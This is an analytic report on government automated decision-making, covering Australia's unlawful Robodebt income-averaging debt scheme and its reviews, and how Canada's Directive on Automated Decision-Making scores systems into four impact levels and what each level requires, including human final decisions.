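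The system had two exception routes, but both depended on the person responding first. If a person said they had never worked for an employer, the online process stopped and an officer was supposed to call. An officer also looked at cases where the person's figures fell outside set tolerances. In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted it after the first letter, so it had reason to expect that many would never reach an officer. Until 20 January 2017 the letters also left out the compliance helpline's number, and many files contained instructions for staff to refer callers back to their online accounts.

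The department planned to have staff assist people its records marked as vulnerable. Glenn thought this sensible but incomplete, because the main marker came from a system for checking whether jobseekers could meet their obligations. A person who fell ill after leaving welfare might not have that marker.

Ms H's case shows that review by an official was sometimes not enough to correct an error. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there all year, and the software raised a debt of $5,874.53. She asked for a reassessment and uploaded bank statements. A compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked the full year, and a debt collector demanded the money. The department already held a December 2010 record in which her employer confirmed that she had left. Nobody checked it until later, and her debt was reduced to zero in January 2017.

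### Two separate failures

The scheme's legal problem was that averaged income did not establish what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, which the law required. The debts that officers had averaged by hand in 2015 had the same defect. Automation was not itself the problem, since social security law allowed automated decisions and the Ombudsman's office saw a delegation in the system's design documents. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

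The other failure was that the department stopped examining individual cases before raising debts. Both failures needed correcting. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the kitchen hand's debt might have been lawful, but no official would have heard that she had no shifts. If an officer had phoned her but still had to average her income when she could not find her payslips, she would have received an unlawful debt anyway. The case study on Roger Clarke's Web-Site also lists faulty inferences and inadequate legal foundations as separate causes, along with poor data-matching.

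Following the Administrative Review Council's 2004 principles on discretion would have exposed little of this. Under the first two, software could calculate a benefit from known fortnightly earnings because the calculation involves no choice. The 2007 guide's advice to trace every business rule to its source was a more useful safeguard. Averaging came from a departmental guideline that allowed it as a last resort. The department automated the method without that condition, which anyone comparing the rule with the guideline would have noticed. Comparing the rule with the Act should then have raised the question of whether averaging could prove a debt at all.

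The recovery fee did involve a discretion. By law it did not apply if the head of the department was satisfied that the person had a reasonable excuse for failing to provide information about their income. The online form put this as a question about whether "any personal factors" had affected the person's ability to declare income correctly. The software added the fee if the person answered no or had not answered by the time it raised the debt.

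This question was a poor substitute for an official's judgement. It appeared before people knew they had a debt, so those who believed they had reported correctly had no reason to think of an excuse. Nor would someone describe a clerk's failure to record their income as a personal factor. An officer who read the file could have noticed the clerk's error and decided against the fee. Glenn discussed this as a risk of fettering discretion but said only the courts could decide whether the safeguards were enough. He also noted that, until recently, the department had applied the fee automatically to its other debts, with some exemptions, so the online system did not introduce the practice.

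### Whether the department consulted the guidance

The department almost certainly knew about the guidance, because it belonged to the working group that produced the 2007 guide, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Ombudsman's office. They conclude that the guide foreshadowed most of the scheme's problems, including the danger that a badly designed screen would limit the information people could give.

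Neither this paper nor Glenn's report says whether the scheme's designers consulted the guide, so it is unclear whether they overlooked it or knew of it and went ahead anyway. The delegation and the question about personal factors suggest that someone considered the legal requirements, but staff could have done so without the guide. The department seems to have consulted narrowly. It did not involve the government's Digital Transformation Office in developing or testing the system. Its risk plan anticipated that staff might resist the change and that the media might misrepresent it, but did not list the possible effects on recipients.

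In 2004 the Council had recommended an independent panel to oversee automated systems, with the Auditor-General, the Ombudsman and community organisations among its members. Such a panel might have made the question easier to answer. In 2017 Meers and colleagues recalled the proposal and suggested that agencies consider something similar for large projects, because outside experts had no influence on the debt system until six months after its launch.

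### The Ombudsman's two investigations

The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and January 2017, when it began its investigation. Glenn found serious faults in the letters, the online screens, staff training and the help available to recipients. He thought it was unreasonable to expect people to gather evidence from several years earlier when the department had the power to obtain it and they did not.

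Glenn was much less critical of the calculations. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had when it raised them, and that the business rules correctly reflected law and policy. Even if the arithmetic was accurate, that did not settle whether an average was adequate evidence of a debt. Glenn knew that entitlements depended on fortnightly income, and he quoted the department's warning that averaging could give incorrect results. But he did not consider whether a debt based on averaging alone was lawful.

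Glenn also defended the scheme against the widely repeated claim that it had an error rate of about 20%. That figure was the share of people who received a first letter and turned out to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy. He replied that the manual process had produced a similar share. The objection is fair, since a letter requesting an explanation is not yet a debt, but the figure does not measure how many of the debts were wrong.

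His eight recommendations covered:

- reassessment of recovery fees that the system had applied automatically
- clearer letters, including an explanation of averaging
- a similar explanation on the online screens
- use of the department's legal powers to get records for people who could not obtain them
- better information, staff training and telephone support
- staff assistance for a wider group of vulnerable people
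- phone calls to vulnerable people who did not reply, and consultation with groups that knew their difficulties
- an evaluation, and further thought about excessive debts, before any expansion

The department and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, agreed to all eight recommendations. None would have ended averaging or required an official to examine every case before the department raised a debt. The department had already made some changes in February 2017. It began sending cases to an officer if the person disputed any part of the assessment or could not find payslips or bank statements, and it extended the time to reply to 28 days.

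Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman followed up in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019). He found that the departments had met most of the recommendations, although the letters still did not properly explain how averaging could affect a debt. The newest online system gave an adequate warning, but the older one, which the department was phasing out, did not. He made four more recommendations, all for clearer explanations of fees, debts or averaging, and the department accepted them.

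The change to the recovery fee cut the share of debts that attracted it from about 71% between July 2016 and January 2017 to about 37% between February 2017 and October 2018. In the later period the department stopped charging people who engaged with it before it raised the debt, treating their willingness to respond as a sign of a reasonable excuse. The rule was still automatic in most cases, but it now favoured the recipient, and an officer could override it where there was evidence of fraud.

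Reassessing the old fees achieved less. The department sent 114,653 letters telling people they could ask for a review. Only 4,857 people contacted the department, and 707 requested a review, about 0.6% of those it wrote to. The letters did not explain why the department had charged the fee or that personal circumstances could matter, and some probably went to old addresses. Manthorpe accepted the recommendation as met but said the department had interpreted it narrowly.

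The department also used its legal powers to obtain records only about 570 times between April 2017 and late 2018, though it raised 211,347 debts between May 2017 and August 2018 alone. It did not need the powers in every case, because some people had their own records, but the gap suggests that it had not returned to its old practice of asking employers on any scale.

Manthorpe was encouraged by a fall in the share of debts that the department later reduced or cancelled, from about 16% before the 2017 report to about 8% after it. Better selection and clearer screens may explain part of the fall. But the department usually reduced or cancelled a debt only if the person came back with evidence, so the figure misses wrong debts that nobody challenged. In February 2018 the department also began processing people who had never responded or had not finished the online process. It was most likely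 to use averaging in those cases, where people were probably also the least likely to challenge a debt.

### The Royal Commission's findings

In August 2022 the government set up a royal commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She reported in July 2023. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her finding that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also called the system extremely rigid, because once the rules were coded, they stayed in place until a person changed them.

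The rigidity made a bad rule much more damaging. Officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year under the manual process, while Meers and colleagues report that the online system generated about 20,000 letters a week. An officer who averaged someone's pay by hand could still notice that the answer looked wrong, and in the 2015 interim process everyone who responded spoke to an officer.

The Australian Greens, a political party, report on their page *Robodebt* that the scheme asserted debts of $1.7 billion against 453,000 people. The government has put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The proposal had suggested savings of $1.5 billion, but the Greens report that the Commission concluded the scheme cost the government a net $565 million after refunds and other expenses.

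Later review found the legal fault, but only in individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many first-level decisions while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention, and the publication of first-level decisions with important legal conclusions.

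Several of the Commission's other recommendations deal with the scheme's two failures. It recommended that proposals for new policies state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. To protect exception routes, it recommended that markers of vulnerability not expire automatically and that staff contact the person before removing one. It also recommended a legal duty for public servants to help the Ombudsman's investigations, which implies that it thought voluntary cooperation was not enough. Its proposals for a legal framework and an auditing body for automated decisions led to later reforms.

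The Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, argued in a joint submission to the Commission that automation as such was not to blame and that criteria for trustworthy automated systems could have prevented the harm. Better design could plausibly have fixed the missing checks and poor screens. But avoiding the averaging rule would have required someone to decide against it, and officers had been averaging people's income by hand before the software existed.

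### What the 2019 guide changed

The Ombudsman, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the Attorney-General's Department revised the 2007 guide in 2019. The new edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide*, was less definite about discretion. It said the Council's view "at that time" was that decision-making systems generally suit only non-discretionary matters. Its chapter on discretion did not repeat the Council's flat rule against automating discretion, but advised agencies to take particular care and consult administrative lawyers.

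The authors gave two examples of questions the courts had not settled. One was whether software could exercise a discretion if it always did so in the person's favour. The revised recovery fee worked much like this for people who responded. The other was whether an agency could automate an unfavourable discretionary decision if it gave the person notice and let them make submissions and ask for a human decision-maker. Robodebt's designers could have claimed to offer some of these protections, because the letters gave notice and people could ask for a reassessment. But the scheme showed that such steps protect only people who receive the notice, understand it and can find the evidence.

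The rewritten guide advised that the power to make automated decisions is beyond doubt only where legislation specifically provides it. The legislation should also name a position, such as the head of the department, with ultimate responsibility. This developed the Council's earlier warning about delegation. Robodebt had a provision for automated decisions, so this advice would not have exposed its main legal fault. The guide also advised that legislation must authorise each business rule and that settled policy or procedure must support it. This advice was more relevant to averaging, but the 2007 guide had already covered the subject.

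The clearest additions to the 2019 edition concern people who enter their own data. Meers and colleagues had called for more guidance on this after Robodebt, and the edition adopts some of their wording almost exactly. People should know from the start what information they will need, what their options are and where to get help. If not responding may lead to an unfavourable decision, the agency must explain this clearly. Support must include offline channels, and staff should be able to see the same screens as the people they help. Agencies should also consider letting people dispute data from a third party, such as an employer.

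The privacy chapter warns that an automated system may calculate new personal information whose reliability is not obvious to the decision-maker. The warning closely fits averaging, since no employer ever paid the kitchen hand the calculated $800 a fortnight. The guide advises designers to identify unreliable information and to prompt for an update before a decision.

The rewritten guide gave less attention to human checks. It recommended more scrutiny of systems whose decisions could cause serious and irreversible harm, but this applied to assessing the system as a whole and did not require an official to look at each serious case. It also recommended that a trained officer be able to make decisions manually, but as part of business continuity, for when a system fails or staff cannot update it in time. That advice did not address cases like Robodebt, where the software worked as its designers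 intended.

Much of the advice on helping officials with discretionary decisions was unchanged from 2007. One addition was that the screen should expressly tell officers when a question is a matter for their judgement. This would help an officer decide whether someone had a reasonable excuse, if the case reached an officer. The guide was still only advice, and its chapters on administrative law and design did not require human review before an unfavourable decision that involved no discretion. An agency could follow those chapters and still automatically issue a debt to someone who never replied, if it had a lawful rule for calculating the amount and had explained the consequences clearly.

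## 2019: Canada's directive and its four impact levels

In the same year that Australia rewrote its guide, Canada's federal government issued rules that departments had to follow. Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 4 March 2019, during a day of discussions with public servants and industry. The directive was meant to guide departments in using AI transparently and accountably, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019).

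The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat initially planned to review it every six months, probably because it expected the early versions to need correction.

### Why the Treasury Board chose a binding rule

The directive grew out of a white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada* (Government of Canada, 2018), which gave federal institutions recommendations on using AI. An early draft had a risk test in an appendix. The test was removed in November 2017, with a note in the version history that it "belongs more in directive format than in this white paper".

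That note is the most direct evidence of why the government wanted a binding rule. A Treasury Board directive can require departments to assess the risks of their software, which a white paper can only recommend. The risk test was probably the forerunner of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire at the centre of the directive.

The white paper argued that AI offered government large gains and serious risks. Software could shorten backlogs that lasted weeks, and it could run through weekends. But for complex tasks that involve values, the paper argued that it would be difficult to ensure a system followed the policy's intention. It also asked which types of decision should always require some human intervention, a question the directive's four levels later settled.

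They also proposed seven principles for all future Treasury Board policy on AI. The first was that "People should always be governed – and perceive to be governed – by people". Another made organisations accountable for the actions of their AI systems, and a third called for reliable alternatives when a system fails or someone cannot use it.

Much of the paper concerned machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples. The Australian guidance had mainly covered systems whose rules people write, and this difference affects discretion. In the drought grant from the earlier examples, an official may accept a late application in special circumstances. If a department trains a model on files from years when officials rarely did so, the model will probably learn to refuse nearly all late applications. The 2007 Australian guide advised tracing rules to the Act or a policy manual,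 but an analyst cannot do that for a rule nobody wrote. The analyst may not even be able to tell how much weight the model gives to lateness.

The directive binds departments, but an applicant may not be able to enforce it. In the law journal *Lex Electronica*, Mabkhout writes that directives guide officials' discretion and make its use more consistent, but have no true binding legal status. A farmer asking a court to overturn a refusal would therefore probably do better to argue that the department had fettered its discretion than that it had broken the directive.

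### Which systems and bodies the directive covers

The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. This includes simple rule-based programs, statistical models and neural networks, whether they automate a decision fully or partially.

The Government of Canada's guide on scope shows that the directive can apply to systems used early in the decision process. It covers software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria it worked out itself, software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, and software that filters job applicants by résumé. A chatbot is covered if officers use it to recommend a course of action, but not if it only directs the public to government websites. Pilots are covered if their results affect real clients, while tests on sample data are not.

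Software falls outside the directive if it performs calculations from published formulas, checks that an applicant has completed every field, or applies straightforward criteria from legislation. Sorting applications by age and province of residence is therefore exempt if the legislation defines those criteria and they need no interpretation. To decide whether the directive covers a system, departments have to consider whether it assists or replaces "human judgment, discretion or critical thought".

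This test works badly when a department has overlooked a discretion. The first version of the drought software checked only the land and the date. Both are straightforward criteria from the Act, so a Canadian department with the same software would probably conclude that the directive did not apply. But the software refused every late applicant, replacing a judgement that the Act gives to an official. The department would complete no assessment, and the directive would not oblige it to consult its lawyers, though either step might have exposed the mistake.

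The original directive covered only external services, those for clients outside the government. The Treasury Board later removed this limit. The directive also excluded national security systems. The current guide advises departments that use such systems for administrative decisions to follow every requirement they can without harming national security. It also says they can sometimes publish an assessment, because the questionnaire is designed to avoid releasing sensitive information.

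Seven bodies that report to Parliament were exempt, including the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed ending this exemption. Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment, and the Canada Revenue Agency are outside the directive because of their founding statutes. The tax agency is a large omission, because the 2018 white paper used it as an example of an organisation that already applied fixed rules by computer. Bodies outside the directive could adopt its requirements by agreement with the Secretariat.

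### How the questionnaire produces a score

Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that measures the project's risks and safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) counted 51 risk questions and 34 safeguard questions. By May 2026, there were 65 and 41, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The calculations below use the 2026 figures.

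The risk questions cover six areas:

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the clients, any need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do and who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its results and whether it keeps learning in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The decision and the line of business it belongs to | 1 | 8 |
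| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health and income, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Source, sensitivity and quality of the data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The points from these areas add up to the raw impact score. The safeguard questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting other people about the project and 67 for measures on data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, such as an audit trail and a process for challenging decisions.

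The calculator takes 15% off the raw score only if a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, or 62 out of 77. The result, as a percentage of the 169 points, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate impact) up to 50%, Level III (high impact) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high impact) anything higher.

Suppose a Canadian department runs the drought grant and has noticed the provision on late applications. It buys a model that reads each late farmer's explanation and decides whether the circumstances are special. In this invented example, the department scores 11 points for the project, 10 for the system, 6 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 27 for impact and 34 for data, which gives a raw score of 92. That is 54.4% of 169, which puts the system at Level III.

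The department then answers the questions on safeguards and scores 61, or 79.2% of the maximum, so the raw score doesn't change and an official must make the final decision on each late application. One more point would bring the department to 80.5% and earn the credit. The raw score would then fall by 15% to 78.2, or 46.3%, and the system would move to Level II, where the model may refuse a farmer without an official's involvement.

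The same thing can happen to any project with a raw score between about 87 and 99. For those projects, the safeguards can remove the requirement for a human decision, as well as reduce the risk that remains after one. The 80% threshold is demanding, which counts in the design's favour. But departments earn points for many kinds of measure, and some of these, such as good privacy practices, don't help a farmer with an unusual reason for being late. A department can even reach 62 points without consulting anyone, since the other safeguards are worth 67.

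A separate rule can lower the score early in a project. The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so on a risk question an unknown counts as a low risk. The effect should be temporary, because departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when they should know much more. They then publish the second version.

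Once the level is set, only a new assessment with updated information can lower it, even if the department has put the required measures in place. The department should repeat the assessment on a schedule and whenever it changes what the system does. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases or are at Level III or IV.

### What the score measures

The directive describes the levels by a decision's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. The effects are usually brief and reversible at Level I and likely to be short-term and reversible at Level II. At Level III they may be ongoing and difficult to reverse, and at Level IV they are often permanent. These descriptions suggest that a department could choose its system's level by judging how badly a decision might affect someone.

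The score depends on more than the harm a decision can do. The questions on impact and type of decision are together worth 60 points, or 35.5% of the total. A system that got all of those points and none in the other areas would be at Level II, and it would need about 27 more points for its project, software or data to reach Level III. A real system with such serious effects would usually get them, because it would probably use sensitive personal information.

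Data counts for slightly more than impact. This is consistent with the white paper, which devoted much of its space to data because poor data can make even well-written software harmful. The weighting suits a learned model, whose behaviour comes from its data. It helps less with a short list of written rules, where the data may be simple and the main danger is a missing rule.

An earlier draft guidance page, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, based the levels partly on the harm that an erroneous decision could reasonably be expected to cause. The 2021 edition's descriptions of the levels refer only to the effects of the decision. Asking about errors helps with unusual cases because it draws a department's attention to the people the system will get wrong. The drought grant is a modest payment for most people, but a wrongful refusal could cause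 someone to lose a farm.

### What each level requires

The impact level determines which requirements apply. The table lists the requirements from the edition the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published in March 2021. Later amendments changed several of them.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | One qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Two qualified experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
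| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice and published details of how the system works | Plain-language notice and published details of how the system works |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Explanation with each refusal | Explanation with each refusal | Explanation with each refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and a completed course | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
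| Continuity plans | None | None | Plans or backup systems for an outage | Plans or backup systems for an outage |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |
| Human involvement | System may decide without direct human involvement | System may decide without direct human involvement | Specific points of human intervention, and a human makes the final decision | Specific points of human intervention, and a human makes the final decision |

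Other duties apply at every level, and a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for them. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. Before launch, it must have processes to test its data for bias and other factors that could make results unfair, and it must monitor the results on a schedule. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case. This makes later review more practical, because a department cannot explain a decision if its supplier refuses to let anyone examine the program.

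A department cannot run a Level IV system without approval from the cabinet ministers on the Treasury Board. This is the strictest check at any of the four levels, and the Australian guides contained nothing comparable.

Peer review gives departments an outside check on their own scoring. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends experts with at least five years' relevant experience and allows one to three months for the review. Reviewers first compare the department's questionnaire answers with its documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has addressed them. The senior official receives the reviewers' report and the department's response before launch.

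Systems at Level I don't need a peer review, however, so if a department wrongly scores its system at that level, no reviewer will check the answers. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and the department has to publish its assessment, so someone else could notice the error. But an outsider who read only the published answers would have little to compare them with.

The white paper's principles called for alternatives both for people who could not use an AI system and for times when the system failed. The directive requires contingency plans only for when a system is unavailable, so these plans offer less to people with unusual cases. If the drought software is running normally but cannot process a farmer's explanation, the department's contingency plan does not apply.

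### What a human final decision protects

At Levels III and IV an official makes the final decision, which seems to settle the problem of discretion. If the drought software were at Level III, it could recommend an outcome for each late application, but only a person could refuse one. This protection is stronger than anything in the Australian guides, which did not require agencies to involve a human in serious decisions.

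The directive does not, however, define a "human intervention point" or specify what the official must look at. A department could have one officer check the farmer's identity midway through the process and another approve a list of recommended refusals at the end of the day. The directive does not require the second officer to read the farmer's letter or give reasons for agreeing with the software. The courts might still hold that this officer had not really exercised the discretion, as the Canadian appeal court held in *Muliadi* about a visa officer who adopted another person's decision.

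The directive also allows software to recommend a result at every level. Under Principle 3 of the Australian Administrative Review Council's 2004 report, the system should not guide an official towards a particular outcome where there is discretion. Canada chose to train officials instead. At Level III, they must complete a course so that they can review, explain and oversee the system. Training may help an officer recognise a bad recommendation, but it does not give them more time to read each file. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed adding an explicit duty to review the system's recommendations and a power to override them.

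### Grading by effect and not by discretion

The impact level determines how much human involvement a decision needs. Whether the law gives an official discretion does not by itself determine the level. The Secretariat advises departments to gather information, before starting the questionnaire, on how the system will assist or replace an official's judgement. Their answers on this may affect the score, along with many other considerations. A department can fully automate a discretionary decision if the score is low enough.

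The directive differs from the Australian principles in small cases. Suppose a department charges $40 to replace a lost permit, and an official may waive the fee for hardship. Software that decides on waivers would probably be at Level I or II, so the directive would let it refuse them without an official, but the Council's Principle 2 would not, because the software would be exercising discretion.

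In other cases the Canadian rule is stricter. Suppose an Act grants a pension to anyone who has lived in Canada for ten years and leaves the official no discretion once the facts are known. The facts may still be hard to establish, for instance if the applicant travelled often and has few records. Because the Council's limits apply to discretion, an agency might conclude that a system could decide the claim. Under the directive, software that weighs such evidence replaces judgement, and if the pension is important enough for the decision to be rated Level III, a person must make the final decision.

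The directive comes closest to explaining this design in its definition of procedural fairness, the duty to give people a fair process. Under that definition, the law requires more fairness when a decision is more significant and has a greater effect on rights and interests. The four levels apply the same idea to software. The Secretariat also describes the requirements as proportionate to the impact level. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, since a department that had an official examine every $40 waiver would have less time for pension decisions.

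Grading by effect also avoids a difficulty in the Australian approach, where an agency has to find all its discretions before it can keep software away from them. A department can usually judge whether a decision will matter to people even if it has misread the statute.

Fairness requires more process when the stakes are higher, but the rule against fettering requires an official who has discretion to be willing to consider an exception whether the fee is $40 or $40,000. The directive does not suspend that rule, so a department could complete its assessment correctly, meet every Level I requirement, and still make unlawful decisions about fee waivers. Neither the directive nor the tool's page explains why the levels do not directly account for discretion.

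The levels also fit poorly with the white paper's first principle, that people should be governed by people. The directive satisfies this principle at Levels III and IV. At the lower levels, the human who governs is the senior official responsible for the whole system, who may never see an individual case. That may have seemed sufficient when the white paper was written in 2018, but a person who receives an automated refusal may not see it that way.

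### What protects an unusual case at Levels I and II

On one reading of the directive, an unusual case at these levels depends entirely on legal advice, monitoring and later review. For example, suppose the drought model has proved reliable and is rated Level II, and a farmer applies four days late after spending June caring for a hospitalised neighbour's cattle. The model's data include no case like this, and it rejects the application.

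Legal advice comes first. The directive requires the department to consult lawyers at the concept stage, and they should notice that the Act gives the choice to an official. They could insist that the department send difficult explanations to staff. If they did, the farmer would have an exception route, but only because of administrative law and a careful lawyer, since the directive does not require one.

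The department must also have a process for testing its data for factors that could make results unfair. At Level II, an expert also reviews the project. Either step might reveal that the old files contain very few successful late applications. These are additional protections, so "entirely" is too strong. Like the legal advice, though, they concern the system as a whole and would help this farmer only if someone had thought of applicants like him before the launch.

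When the farmer applies, a notice tells him that software will make the decision. The notice gives him no right to ask for an official instead, and nothing in the table requires the system to stop when a case is unfamiliar. The directive lets the department decide whether to add such a feature, though many sensible designers would.

After the refusal, the department must explain the decision to the farmer and tell him of any applicable way to challenge it. The word "applicable" limits this duty to reviews and appeals that already exist. If the Act provides an appeal and the farmer uses it, an official or tribunal will finally consider the neighbour's cattle.

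Monitoring may help later applicants, but it is unlikely to help this farmer unless the department reopens old cases. The department has to check on a schedule that results comply with the programme's legislation, and a table showing that the model had refused every late application for a year would be a strong warning.

One possible counter-argument rests on a separate clause, which requires the department to ensure that a system "allows for human intervention, when appropriate", in line with the table. Under the table, decisions at Levels I and II "may be rendered without direct human involvement". That permits a system to work alone, but it need not mean that staff can be prevented from intervening when a case goes wrong. On this view, the directive always included some power to intervene, even at the lowest level.

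The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's later comments lend this view some support. In 2024 it proposed wording under which staff could override the system at Levels I and II. In its consultation slides, the Secretariat explained that it wanted to "clarify" that people are still involved in quality checks and overrides even when the system makes the decision. The word "clarify" implies that the Secretariat thought this was already the intention. However, a department could not easily have learned this from the 2021 edition, which did not mention overrides. Even a department that accepted the broader reading would have to decide for itself when intervention was "appropriate".

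A published assessment of a system for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, shows the weaker protection at Level I. The system helped staff prioritize active claims, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. It scored 30 for risk and 29 for safeguards under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I. If clients inquired about their files, officers would do a recalculation. But at Level I the directive did not require the department to tell clients that it was using the system, so they might not have known to inquire.

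## 2020 to 2026: how Canadian departments complied and how the directive was revised

From 1 April 2020, Canadian departments had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each new system covered by the directive, and publish the result. Publication is the easiest of the directive's duties to check, because anyone can count the assessments on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data and documents. People outside a department cannot tell whether an officer read a file before refusing it.

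### The published assessments

The number of published assessments grew slowly. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted five in April 2022, three years after the directive took effect. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* put the total at 18 in April 2024, and Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, found 32 two years later. Departments therefore published about seven assessments a year in both two-year periods after April 2022, up from fewer than two a year before then.

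Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the directive at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, wrote their report to support consultations on changing it. They gave three possible reasons for the low count: the directive covered only systems that departments developed or procured after April 2020, many departments had moved staff to the pandemic response, and some may not have known about the directive or which cases it covered. They expected the rate to increase as awareness spread. The first two reasons have weakened with time, but the third is harder to dismiss, because a department that does not realise the directive applies will not publish anything.

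The Open Government Portal gives the release dates of individual records, including these fourteen:

| Year released | Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada | Other departments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | ArriveCAN proof of vaccination (Public Health Agency of Canada) |
| 2022 | Sorting of overseas visitor visa applications; visitor records; privately sponsored refugees | Mental Health Benefit (Veterans Affairs Canada) |
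| 2023 | Post-graduation and other work permits; International Experience Canada work permits | None |
| 2024 | None | Disability benefit (Veterans Affairs Canada); Knockri staffing pilot (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat); Griffeye image classification and Voice 2 Text transcription (Royal Canadian Mounted Police); assistant for the pay backlog (Public Services and Procurement Canada); Remote Reporting app (Canada Border Services Agency) |
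| 2025 | Facial recognition for passports | None |

The immigration department published six of the fourteen assessments. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* similarly found that nearly half of all published assessments concern the department's systems. The department may have been more diligent than others, or quicker to see that the directive applied to it, so its large share doesn't necessarily mean that immigration carries most of the risk.

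The directive also requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule, but the portal's modification dates are little help in checking whether they do. Eight of the fourteen records, from five departments, changed between 20 and 22 November 2024. This suggests a change to the portal itself, since five departments are unlikely to have reassessed eight systems in the same three days.

Officials must make the final decision only at Levels III and IV, so counting the records by impact level would reveal more about discretion than counting them by year. The portal lists each record's title, publisher and dates but not its level, so readers have to open the files one at a time to find out how many federal systems may refuse people without an official.

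The assessments cover systems that affect officials' choices in different ways. The one for overseas visitor visas, released in January 2022, concerns software that sorts applications, which can protect or harm an unusual applicant. Suppose a visitor's bank statement shows one large recent deposit, and her application includes a letter explaining that it came from the sale of her late father's house. If the software puts her in a group for careful reading, it has directed an exceptional case to an officer who will see the letter. If it puts her in a group that officers associate with weak applications, the officer has the same legal power but may read the letter with refusal already in mind.

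Other immigration projects deal with the decision more directly. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for couples describes a project to "streamline the eligibility assessment" of both the sponsor and the applicant. The department describes its work permit projects in similar terms. Streamlining can take several forms, and the form matters a great deal to someone with an unusual marriage. Software that can only confirm that a couple qualifies would leave every doubtful case to an officer, but if it could also suggest refusals, it would raise the problem of staff who accept most suggestions.

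The Level I assessment for employment insurance shows a less visible effect. The federal register of AI systems lists what appears to be the same tool, which is meant to find claims that a recalculation would not change so that staff can spend their time on the others. The software never refuses anyone, but it determines which claims officers are likely to leave alone. If it wrongly sets aside the claim of someone who is owed more, that person receives no new decision and so has nothing to appeal. An officer will recalculate the claim on request, but the claimant may not know to ask.

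### The assessments beside wider counts of federal AI

The number of published assessments is very small compared with two wider counts of AI use. *Canadian government used AI in over 300 initiatives* (Snyder, 2024) reported the first, in which Joanna Redden of Western University and other researchers used access-to-information requests, news reports and parliamentary documents to compile 303 uses of AI by federal agencies and other bodies. There were 18 published assessments at the time.

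The comparison is weaker evidence of non-compliance than it appears, because the database included many uses that the directive did not cover. For example, agencies had used AI to test climate models, which involves no decision about anyone. They had also used it to predict tax outcomes, and the Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive. According to CTV News, the government responded that the directive requires an assessment where AI can have significant impacts, such as when it helps to make administrative decisions.

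The second count comes from the government, which published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. The register covered 42 institutions and more than 400 systems, from early research to tools in daily use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in production, and that 86% were for internal use.

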